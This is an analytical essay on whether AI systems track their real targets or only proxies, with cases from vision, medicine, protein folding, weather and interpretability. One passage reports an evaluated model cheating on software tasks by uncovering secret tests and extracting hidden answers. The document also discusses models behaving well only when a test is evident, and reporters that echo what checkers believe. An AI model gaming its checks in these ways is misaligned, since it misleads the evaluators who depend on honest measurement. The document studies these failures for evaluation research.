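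When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But a little variation is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, agents that had always found it in the top right corner kept heading there even after the researchers spread it over a wider area in training, and the habit faded only when that area was quite large.

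Two other games show proxies that a designer might not think to list. In one, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape. In the other, the agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it helped to collect every one. When keys were plentiful, the agent still collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward.

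### Answering questions about an image without the image

All these systems are several years old, and today's leading models train on far more varied data. But tests of models that accept both pictures and text suggest that many proxies are still available, at least in the benchmarks developers use to compare them.

The basic method is to remove something the answer should require. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests models on four versions of each multiple-choice question, all with the same answer options: complete, without the image, without the question, and with neither. If a model does well on the options alone, the test contains clues that have nothing to do with medicine or vision.

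Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from two sets of medical questions published by leading journals. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. Answering correctly without the images isn't necessarily a fault in the model, because the questions also describe the patient's symptoms and history, from which a good doctor could often reach the diagnosis. But it does make a score of 87% on the *JAMA* questions poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

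The researchers also selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the picture and 37.7% without it. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, the score without pictures dropped to 20%. So the original set of options had been helping the model somewhat, perhaps because it had seen similar questions in training.

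*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiled 7,706 questions from six medical collections and tested thirteen configurations of openly available models. Average accuracy was 62.6% on the complete questions, 54.0% without the images and 29.7% on the options alone. One clue was that the correct option was sometimes longer and more specific than the others. When the researchers rewrote 306 such questions to remove this difference without changing the medicine, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. This drop is stronger evidence than a high score on partial input, because it shows that models used the clue even when they had the whole question.

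Wang and colleagues then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer such clues. Accuracy without the images was only 5.2%, well below guessing, so the wording of these questions must often point to a wrong answer. A low score without images shows that the text isn't enough, but the questions could still be unfair in other ways.

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues trained a small language model that can't process images on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average, so an agency that selected on this test would have chosen a model that can't process images.

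Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of questions about pictures and videos. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Ratios like this overstate the problem, because guessing gets some answers right. On Gu's 175 questions, GPT-5 kept 57% of its score without the picture, but only 38% of the part above chance.

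Scores without images also depend on how the models are prompted. The models in *Mirage* often described the missing image in confident detail, and they scored higher when they weren't told it was missing than when they were told to guess. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4% on Gu's questions without pictures, mainly because it refused to answer. Running only one version of the test can therefore underestimate how well a model could score from the text alone.

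One of Gu's tests gives good evidence that the models do use pictures when they have them. For 40 questions, the researchers replaced the picture with one that made a different option correct and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a brittle reliance on learned pairings of pictures and answers, though they acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder. But a model that ignored the pictures would give the same answer to both versions of a question, and that answer could be correct for only one of them, so its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so something in the picture must have changed its answer on at least a third of the questions. It could have been an arrow or a printed label rather than the disease.

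Other studies also found that current models use images to some extent. In *IMCBench* (2026), where models discuss skin complaints with simulated patients, scores dropped when the model had only the patient's description. *ASTERISM* (2026) tested 23 models on questions that each come with several images. A single image gave the typical model 78% of the benefit of having them all on questions that an audit had rejected because one image or the text alone was enough, compared with 18% on the questions the audit had kept. Some of this contrast follows from how the audit sorted the questions, but every model showed it, so how much proxy use a score hides depends heavily on the test.

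### When the scorer is the proxy

A test compares a system's answers with a label, an answer key or the output of a checking program, rather than with the target itself, and any of these substitutes can differ from the target. For example, Zech and colleagues obtained the pneumonia labels for Mount Sinai with a program that read radiologists' reports and counted a picture as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A network could therefore get full marks by predicting what radiologists write.

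This matters more as systems get better at finding unexpected ways to score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into the problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A checking program decides whether the model has completed a task.

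GPT-5.6 Sol often passed the check without doing the work as intended. In one task it revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on how one treats the attempts that involved cheating.

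| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

The first treatment is METR's usual one, but it may be too harsh, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Leaving out the cheating attempts discards all the data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The gap between the first and last figures matters most for the question of proxies, because it shows that the same behaviour looks more than twenty times as capable if the target is "pass the checks" as it does if the target is "do the task as set".

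Signs that a test is under way can also serve as a proxy. If a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test, it will pass every test that looks like one.

### Reporters that tell checkers what they already believe

METR could recognise the cheating when it examined the attempts. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a harder case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show, and to do that well it may need an internal state that corresponds to whether the diamond is still there. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. A person watching the screen sees nothing wrong, although the system may contain the information that the diamond is gone.

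To get this information, the owners train a reporter, an additional network that reads the system's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Training requires correct answers, which the owners get from people who have watched the footage. Two different reporters would do well. An honest reporter translates the system's state into an answer, while an imitator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

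The honest reporter and the imitator agree whenever the checkers are right. They differ only when the checkers have been fooled, which is when the owners need help, and the checkers will then mark the honest answer wrong. Suppose the checkers label 10,000 cases and a hidden trick fools them in 200. The honest reporter will score 98% and the imitator 100%, so selection will favour the imitator. A larger test marked by the same checkers will favour it more decisively.

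The CoinRun remedy is difficult to apply here. Moving the coin worked because the experimenters always knew where it was. The owners could stage some thefts that the checkers don't detect, and reward the reporter for getting those right. This would eliminate a reporter that imitates the checkers, but not one that imitates the better-informed owners. Christiano and colleagues considered several other ways to make training favour the honest reporter, such as penalising reporters that need a lot of computation, and described how each could fail.

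Ordinary diagnosis has a milder form of the honest-reporter problem. If pathologists miss 3% of metastases and a network learns from their verdicts, the network will score best by missing the same ones. But pathologists can check their verdicts against the patient's later history or a chemical stain that marks tumour cells. The problem is serious where no better check exists.

### The objection that a proxy is real too

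Someone could accept all these cases and still deny that they show success without tracking. Classifier B follows a real colour, the pneumonia network picked up real differences between hospitals, and the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found do predict the label in new photographs. On this view, the no-miracles argument was right, because each system succeeded by tracking something in the world.

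The objection is correct, and it means that discarding failures does not remove the need for a link to the world. But that link can be to a proxy, as it was for Classifier B, and a buyer needs to know whether it is to the target.

A network's target has to come from what people want the system for, whatever one thinks about the frog and its fly. Defining the target as whatever the network tracks would not solve the problem, because every network tracks something perfectly, even if only whether a picture makes it answer "cow". No network could then fail to track its target, and success would no longer be evidence of anything.

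Hospitals are a harder example than grass because the hospital is real evidence about pneumonia. If a third of the patients at one hospital have the disease and a hundredth of those at another, a sensible doctor will take that into account. But the doctor at Mount Sinai already knows where the patient is, so a network whose advantage comes from recognising the hospital gives that doctor no new information. This is why the network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.805 on Mount Sinai's own patients.

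A proxy can even hold at every hospital and still fail the patients who most need a diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Such a network could do well on X-rays from anywhere, since the treatment is much the same worldwide. In an emergency department, it would miss patients who haven't been treated, because they don't have a tube yet.

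## Testing the system where target and proxy come apart

A list of suspected proxies is useful only if someone then separates them from the target, which takes two kinds of change. The tester can change only the proxy, for example by staining a second slice of the same tissue using another laboratory's method. The tester can also change only the target, by comparing healthy and metastatic tissue that one laboratory stained on the same day.

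A network that tracks metastases has to pass both tests, because a network can pass either one alone without tracking them. If it calls every slide healthy, its verdict never changes when the stain changes. If it reacts to almost any difference between slides, its verdict will usually change when the tissue goes from healthy to metastatic.

The tester should write down beforehand what each hypothesis predicts, preferably with numbers, because people can interpret a middling result as support for either one. The test also needs a control. If the second laboratory's slides are blurred as well as differently stained, the blur could have caused any drop in accuracy. Pathologists could read the same slides to check that the tumours are still visible, or the tester could blur the original slides to the same degree and see whether accuracy drops just as far.

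Testers often can't change one feature at a time, so they use data from another hospital, where the stain, scanner and patients may all differ. A pass is then evidence against reliance on several proxies at once, but a failure is harder to trace to a cause.

### Slides from two hospitals

Pizzochero and Ratti ran a test of this kind on lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. They trained ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, on patches cropped from slides at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Half the patches showed metastases, according to pathologists' annotations. They kept two of the hospital's ten slides out of training and repeated the training with five random seeds, without choosing among the results. The average AUC was 0.98 on the held-out slides and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital, which prepared and stained its slides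 differently.

Pizzochero and Ratti call the gap small and conclude that the network learned features the two hospitals share. But the network ranked a healthy patch above a metastatic one in 2 pairs out of 100 at Radboud and 6 out of 100 at Canisius, so one could also say its errors tripled. A standard fixed in advance would have settled which description matters. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so if Canisius's stain raised every patch's score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who kept Radboud's cut-off would get many false alarms.

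The general look of Radboud's slides could not have been a proxy in the way that grass was, because every training patch came from Radboud and so healthy and metastatic tissue shared that look. The pneumonia networks, by contrast, gained by recognising the hospital. The network could still have learned a narrower rule, such as a shade of purple that tumour cells take on only in Radboud's stain. The Canisius slides test for such a rule. But the training procedure had also varied the brightness and colour of the patches at random, which discourages reliance on exact shades, so the network was partly prepared for the test. That preparation is good for a hospital that wants to use the network, but it makes its success on the Canisius slides less surprising.

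The result is evidence against the network depending mainly on something peculiar to Radboud. It isn't evidence against the network using a proxy that both hospitals share, a limitation DeGrave and colleagues warned about for chest X-rays. If metastatic patches at both hospitals had more crowded cells, a network that measured crowding would do well at both but raise false alarms over crowded healthy tissue. A tester would need crowded healthy patches and sparse metastatic ones to detect this, and a third hospital might not supply them.

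### A distance measured inside the network

Pizzochero and Ratti go on to ask how new the Canisius patches really were to the network. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates evidence it was built to fit and predicts evidence it was not. For a network, Pizzochero and Ratti make this a matter of degree: a correct answer is more of an accommodation the more its input shares the patterns on which training selected the network. (They later use this idea against the no-miracles argument.) Nobody can count shared patterns directly, so they propose a substitute, the prediction score:

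$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert z(x) - z(x^{(j)}) \rVert$$

Here $z(x)$ is the vector of 512 numbers that the network computes for patch $x$ just before its final answer, scaled to length 1. The patches $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(k)}$ are the $k$ training patches whose vectors are nearest to it. None of the numbers is negative, so two vectors can be at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and $S$ lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0 would be pure accommodation and a score of 1 pure prediction.

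With $k = 10$, the median score was 0.11 for the Canisius patches that the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. Nine in ten correct answers scored below 0.21. Among correct answers, the network's confidence fell steeply as the score rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 at $k = 100$. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the successes were mostly accommodations, and that the network tends to fail on inputs unlike its training data.

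This reading is flawed because the score depends on the network's own representations. Suppose a network tracked metastases perfectly and had discarded all other information by its last stage. It would give every metastatic patch one list of numbers and every healthy patch another. A metastatic patch from any hospital, in any stain, would then match metastatic training patches exactly and score 0, so complete success at ignoring the stain would look like pure accommodation. Classifier B would also score 0 on a camel in a meadow, because its internal state would be the same as for the cows on grass in its training data, but its answer would be wrong. A low score is therefore compatible both with tracking the target and with relying on a proxy.

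Pizzochero and Ratti's comparison has the same ambiguity. For correct answers, the medians ranged from 0.10 at $k = 1$ to 0.18 at $k = 1000$ on held-out Radboud patches, and from 0.10 to 0.19 for Canisius. They take the match as support for accommodation, but we would also expect it from a network that had learned to ignore differences in staining.

The score may correlate with confidence partly because of geometry. Suppose the two classes are at right angles and a doubtful patch falls between them, at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearer one. Its score is $\sqrt{2}\sin(\varphi/2)$, which is 0 at the class itself and 0.54 halfway, where the network is undecided. Doubtful patches would therefore get higher scores whichever hospital they came from. In the real network, the training patches form two arcs rather than two points, but the network's answer still depends only on the numbers used to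 compute the score. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes the errors. A better test would measure unfamiliarity without using the network, for example as a difference in stain colour, and check whether accuracy falls as unfamiliarity increases.

Pizzochero and Ratti also scored ESM-2, a protein model from Meta with 650 million parameters, to show that the result isn't peculiar to a small network. They took 300 proteins whose database entries date from 2026, at least five years after the model's training data, and hid 15% of the amino acids in each. For the 5,583 amino acids that ESM-2 filled in correctly, the median score at $k = 10$ was 0.17, measured against a sample of 10,000 older sequences. This check has the same weakness. It also averages the model's internal numbers over a whole protein, so two proteins can be close on average and still differ at the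 hidden position. Scores for scrambled sequences would help show whether 0.17 is low.

Pizzochero and Ratti may still be right about ESM-2. They point out that most new entries in a protein database are related to old ones. This is evidence of familiarity that doesn't depend on the model's representations, and it raises the question of whether protein models work by family resemblance.

### Taking away a protein's relatives

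AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its own sequence and those of its evolutionary relatives. The relatives' sequences help because two positions that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. But a protein in a cell folds without information about its relatives. Its own sequence and the laws of physics bring it to a low-energy shape. If the target is this physical fit between sequence and shape, resemblance to relatives is an obvious proxy that a test can remove.

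Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested AlphaFold where target and proxy differ by giving it a sequence without its relatives, together with a candidate shape that might be nearly right or badly wrong. They reasoned that if AlphaFold had learned something like an energy function, its confidence should follow the candidate's accuracy. In early trials, AlphaFold was overconfident when the candidate came with a sequence much like the target protein's, which meant that sequence similarity was another proxy. So they blanked out the candidate's sequence and removed most of the side-chain atoms that could have revealed it.

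On 133 proteins with thousands of candidate structures each, a score built mainly from AlphaFold's confidence had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' accuracy. The hand-designed energy function of Rosetta, an older program, reached 0.760. Without related proteins or candidate structures as input, AlphaFold's own structures were poor, averaging 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so it could apparently recognise good structures that it couldn't find. The method also beat every entrant in the CASP14 contest for judging candidate structures. The proteins there were a fresh sample, so memory of particular answers is an unlikely explanation.

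This is good evidence that AlphaFold responds to more than family resemblance. But Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for a function whose best value is near the natural shape, and don't claim that AlphaFold calculates physical energies. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, which tested AlphaFold on what binds to a protein called LC8, also found evidence of a learned energy function, but concluded that it probably doesn't resemble the natural one except near its minima. Such a function could rank rough copies of one shape very well but be unreliable for comparing two quite different shapes.

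### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two quite different shapes. They make a hard test because one sequence, with one set of relatives, has two correct answers. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested AlphaFold on 92 of them. Both shapes of each protein were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. Several versions of AlphaFold together generated more than 280,000 predicted structures and found both shapes for 32 of the proteins. They succeeded for only one of seven further proteins outside the training data, despite a similar number of attempts.

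Chakravarty and colleagues also used Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to choose between the two shapes. It picked the more stable one half the time, which is no better than chance.

Their most telling case is RfaH, a bacterial protein whose tail is a bundle of helices while it rests against the rest of the protein and a flat sheet after the protein switches. Experiments show that the tail by itself folds into a sheet, but when Chakravarty and colleagues entered only the tail's sequence, all 25 predictions were helical. Removing the rest of the protein changed the correct structure but left the tail's familiar sequence intact, and the predictions still matched the helical form, which was probably in the training data.

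Still, AlphaFold might fail on such proteins because their relatives supply too little information, rather than because it relies on memorized structures. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tried to distinguish these explanations using CFold, a network with AlphaFold 2's design that other researchers had trained on a restricted set of structures. The set included both shapes of one fold-switching protein but only one shape of each of seven others. Schafer and Porter predicted in advance that CFold would find the missing shapes with high confidence if AlphaFold 2 had learned general principles of folding. If AlphaFold 2 relied on structures from its training, CFold would miss them or give high confidence to wrong ones. After 1,300 to 4,300 attempts per protein, CFold had found one of the seven missing shapes,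 or none under a stricter standard of accuracy.

Schafer and Porter mention another explanation, that AlphaFold 2's larger and more varied training set taught it broader principles than CFold could learn. They think this is less likely, because earlier work found that the same design does nearly as well when trained on 10,000 structures as on over 100,000, and CFold had more than 50,000. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a network could learn common folds from 10,000 structures and still need many more for rare ones. Schafer and Porter say the most solid test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except the disputed shapes, which would take a great deal of computing.

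The dispute was still going in 2026. Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues had argued that AlphaFold 2 infers the second shape from patterns of shared mutation in small clusters of relatives, because scrambling those patterns made correct predictions rarer. In *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Lee and Porter (2026) replied by running twelve of these clusters through CFold, and none of the 1,200 resulting structures matched experiment. Porter is a party to the dispute and worked on all three of the critical papers. Her side's result is about what training must supply, though, while Wayment-Steele's is about the input, so both could be right if AlphaFold 2 needs the mutation patterns to retrieve a shape it learned in training.

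Memorization doesn't explain every success, however. Lee and Porter report that CFold correctly predicted 57% of the alternative shapes in a broader collection, none of which it had seen in training. These mostly involved small or moderate rearrangements. AlphaFold's design can evidently extend what it learns to nearby shapes, though it does much worse with distant ones. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) suggests that even nearby shapes can be difficult. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, a similar system, had limited accuracy in predicting how far single mutations deform a protein, especially when the mutation had a strong effect.

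### Binding sites that should no longer bind

AlphaFold 3 and its competitors also predict where a small molecule, called a ligand, attaches to a protein, which matters a great deal to drug developers. Chemistry gives fairly clear expectations about what should prevent this attachment. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) made changes that should weaken or destroy it. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. They replaced all eleven amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, in three different ways, and predicted the results with AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay bound.

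| Binding site | Probability bound in simulation | Where the four systems put the ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | In the site |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 | In the same position or nearly so |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site | 0.00 | Entirely in the site (two systems), or shifted but still drawn to it (two) |
| Amino acids with dissimilar properties | 0.00 | In the site, little changed |

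In the simulations, ATP still touches the protein's backbone after everything is replaced with glycine, and it often stays in place, so a system that leaves it there isn't clearly wrong. The other two changes are a fair test, and the systems did badly on them. Some of the predicted structures even had overlapping atoms.

Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, a protein outside the training data, and three of the four systems again kept the ligand nearly in place. The systems can't have been recalling that particular structure. They probably responded to the protein's general resemblance to others. Masters and colleagues suggest that a search for related proteins and known structures will return much the same results after the changes, so much of the input stays the same.

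In a wider test, they altered the binding sites of 285 complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. Among high-confidence predictions, the ligand was in its natural position in 78% of cases before the changes and 42% to 52% afterwards. The figure would have stayed near 78% if AlphaFold 3 had ignored the binding site, and should have fallen close to zero if it tracked binding, at least where the new amino acids blocked the site. AlphaFold 3 is in between, like Classifier C, though it relies on the proxy far more than C does. However, these systems always have to put the ligand somewhere. They can indicate that it doesn't bind only through low confidence or an odd position, and their training on known complexes gave them little practice at either.

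Masters and colleagues changed ligands too. They added methyl groups one by one to glucose in its usual binding site, which removes its hydrogen bonds and makes it bulkier. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the site after the first addition, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their simulations the glucose still had a 0.81 probability of being bound at that point, down from 0.91, and the probability fell to 0.06 only after the second addition. On this evidence, Chai-1 moved the glucose too early. A tester who relied only on the general expectation that methyl groups prevent binding would have scored this error as a success.

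*Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* (2026) found a similar dependence on familiar molecules when Boltz-2 was used to separate ligands that bind from those that don't. Boltz-2 did very well on one protein and worse than a basic docking program on another. It did better where the true binders resembled compounds in its training data.

### Weather that is not in the record

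Learned weather models use the present state of the atmosphere to compute its state some hours later. Their target is how the atmosphere will develop. A possible proxy is how similar-looking weather developed in the past. As with proteins, the target and proxy usually agree.

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a model trained on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2017. They started it from an average atmosphere, smoother than any real day, and added a disturbance in one place. In a real atmosphere, the effects of a disturbance spread at limited speeds. Nothing in the training enforced this, so Hakim and Masanam expected the model to produce effects all over the globe at once. Instead, the effects spread outward realistically.

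One experiment created a region of low pressure about five kilometres up without adjusting the wind to match. After an hour, air in the model was flowing towards the low. After six hours, the wind had turned to blow almost around the low, as the Earth's rotation should cause it to. This was a hard test because real weather away from the tropics rarely has wind and pressure so far out of balance.

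Another experiment comes close to changing the target while keeping the proxy. Hakim and Masanam placed low-pressure areas of different strengths in the model's tropical Atlantic. Weak ones did not develop, while those deeper than about 5 hectopascals quickly intensified into hurricanes. They then repeated a strong case with the same initial pressure and winds but all the water vapour removed. Hurricanes get their energy from condensing vapour, so a dry storm should die, and the model's storm did.

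These results make it hard to believe that Pangu-Weather simply matches whole weather maps to past ones. But Hakim and Masanam chose well-known phenomena, judged the results mainly by their general form, and ran no physics-based model for comparison. A network could pass these tests by learning many local regularities, such as "lows in dry air fade", that hold only in ordinary weather.

Rare events are a harder test. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models. It did worse on the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023, which an average over all storms would have hidden.

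In a more controlled test, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed the strongest cyclones from a model's training data and then checked whether it could forecast such storms (*Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, 2025). "Gray swans" are extreme events that are possible but missing from the record. As with CFold, the experimenters know exactly what the model has not seen. Strong and weak storms follow largely the same physics, so a model that had learned the physics should be able to extrapolate at least partway to the stronger ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) lists this study among evaluations that exposed substantial shortcomings, along with work by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) on record-breaking weather.

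*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* also partly answers those evaluations. It tests three recent models that forecast a range of possible outcomes, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two versions built for operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is strong evidence against the view that learned models are generally poor at dangerous storms. It leaves Sun's question open, because these models' training data still included strong storms. Their storm intensities also stayed close to those in the reconstructed weather of their main training data, even after further training on a different source, which suggests that the main training data still influences their forecasts.

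Extreme cases are scarce, but testers may be able to create more. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) applies gradient descent to the starting conditions of a forecast instead of to a network's parameters. Small changes to the atmosphere before Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, produced a simulated storm that struck the American East Coast as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. A storm like this could be a useful test case if an independent physics-based model confirms that the atmosphere would behave that way, since a learned model's own simulation can't be evidence that the model is right about extremes.

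### What a pass and a failure license

Passing a test rules out only the proxies that the test varied. The metastasis network can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that, before the test at the second hospital, someone assigns a 45% probability that the network tracks metastases, 45% that it relies on a shade peculiar to Radboud's stain, and 10% that it relies on crowded cells, which accompany metastases at both hospitals. The chances of a pass are also invented.

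| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a pass | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks metastases | 45% | 90% | 75% | 10% |
| Relies on Radboud's shade | 45% | 10% | 8% | 88% |
| Relies on crowded cells | 10% | 90% | 17% | 2% |

A pass makes tracking more probable, but it raises the probability of the crowding hypothesis by the same factor. Tracking was four and a half times as probable as crowding before the test and remains so afterwards. Testing at ten more hospitals with different stains would not change that ratio, but testing on a few dozen patches of crowded healthy tissue might. The range of the variation matters too. The agents in the cheese maze kept heading for the usual corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area in training.

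A failure shows that the outputs depend on something that the test changed. To attribute the failure to a proxy, the tester has to rule out other causes: the target may have become hard to recognise, the input may have lacked necessary information, or the supposedly correct answer may have been wrong, as with the glucose. The pattern of errors often helps, because a network that simply cannot handle the changed input should make scattered mistakes. All 25 predictions for RfaH's tail gave the same wrong shape, the one that the familiar sequence suggested, and predictions still placed the ATP in a site that no longer held it. Errors that consistently match a proxy are better evidence of reliance on it than a low score is.

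Even a clear failure applies only to the inputs tested. AlphaFold makes mistakes on fold-switching proteins, but it is still successful at ranking candidate structures, and a chemist working with an ordinary protein from a well-studied family may have little reason to worry about those mistakes.

A shift test also loses some of its value if developers use it to choose a network. If they train a hundred networks and keep the one that does best at the second hospital, they have selected for performance at that hospital too. A proxy that happens to work at both hospitals will pass, just as grass did in the agency's original test. The buyer therefore needs a shift that the developers have not already used.

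## Looking for the target inside the network

Shift tests use only a network's answers. Anyone who has the network's parameters can also read and change every number it computes between the input and the answer. Even a small network produces thousands of these numbers, called activations, for each photograph, and none is labeled. The task is to find out whether some pattern among them tracks the target and whether the answer depends on that pattern.

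### Reading a variable from the activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a feature of the input from a network's activations, while leaving the network itself unchanged. The commonest kind is linear:

$$\hat{s} = Wh + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, $\hat{s}$ is the probe's estimate of the feature, and researchers fit $W$ and $b$ to labelled examples. If the probe does well on new examples, the layer carries information about the feature that a weighted sum can extract.

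The same proxies that make test results misleading can make probe results misleading. On the agency's own photographs, a probe for the animal would seem to succeed in Classifier B because it would be reading the state for green. The agency therefore has to use photographs in which animal and background vary independently.

The experimenter may also credit the network with something the probe learned to do. A photograph of a cow contains the cow's outline, so a complex enough probe could learn to find cows from the raw pixels. One control is to train the same probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random parameters, and see how much worse it does. Another is to train the probe on meaningless labels, as John Hewitt and Percy Liang did in 2019 with language networks by giving each word a random label. More complex probes were hardly better at reading real grammatical categories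 but much better at learning the random labels, so their success on the categories was weaker evidence about the network.

Controls can show that the information comes from training, but not whether the network uses it. In *RigidBench* (2026), probes could read the position of simulated objects from most layers of Wan, a video-generating model, but could read velocity and orientation only weakly. The paper acknowledges that Wan might still make its videos without using the position it encodes. Conversely, *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) points out that a model's forecasts can depend on a physical quantity that no linear probe can read.

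### Changing the state to see whether the answer follows

Researchers test whether a network uses an internal state by changing that state. In a method called activation patching, they might run the network on a picture of a cow and then on a picture of a camel, replacing the activations that seem to encode the animal in the second run with those from the first. If the answer changes from "camel" to "cow", it depends on the activations they copied.

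*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applied it to a transformer, the design behind most language models, that predicted sequences involving two interacting agents. Probes had found states resembling the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about each agent. When the researchers replaced these states with ones from a different sequence, the network predicted that sequence's next item almost as well as it normally predicted the next item of the sequence it was given.

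An intervention can still mislead. The copied activations may carry the grass along with the cow, or the change may put the network into a condition that no real photograph would produce and make it behave in ways it otherwise never would. Swapping activations between two photographs of cows on different backgrounds would help detect the first problem, because the answer should stay the same. A random change of the same size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. Patching results can also vary substantially with the procedure and with how one measures the effect, as Zhang and Nanda found (cited in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, 2026). Finally, an intervention tests the network only on the inputs used. In Classifier C, patching the animal's state would change the answer on clear pictures but not on blurred ones.

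### A network that adds on a clock

The most complete account of how a trained network works describes a very small one. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a single-layer transformer that had learned addition on a 113-hour clock, where sums wrap around just as 8 + 7 gives 3 on a twelve-hour clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest. Much later in training, it became almost perfect on the rest too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

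By studying the parameters and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network did it. It turns each number into a position on a circle, stored as a sine and a cosine, and does this for several circles on which the numbers run round at different speeds. It then combines the positions of $a$ and $b$ using rules from trigonometry, such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Each possible answer $c$ gets a score that is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

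$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

with a different whole number $k$ for each circle. Every term is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. With only one circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, which is almost a tie, but a wrong answer that comes close on one circle is usually further off on the others.

The researchers confirmed this account by removing frequencies from the network. Removing the few that the account relies on damaged the network's performance, while removing the others improved it. They also found that the circular structure was already developing while the network was still failing on unfamiliar sums. At that stage, looking inside the network would have been a better way to predict its eventual success than looking at its test score.

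This is strong evidence of a state that tracks the target, but the case is unusually favourable because researchers can check all 12,769 sums, the correct answer has an exact definition, and trigonometry supplied a description to look for. Even here, researchers could not have identified the method from the score alone. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks of slightly different design can solve the same problem by a different procedure.

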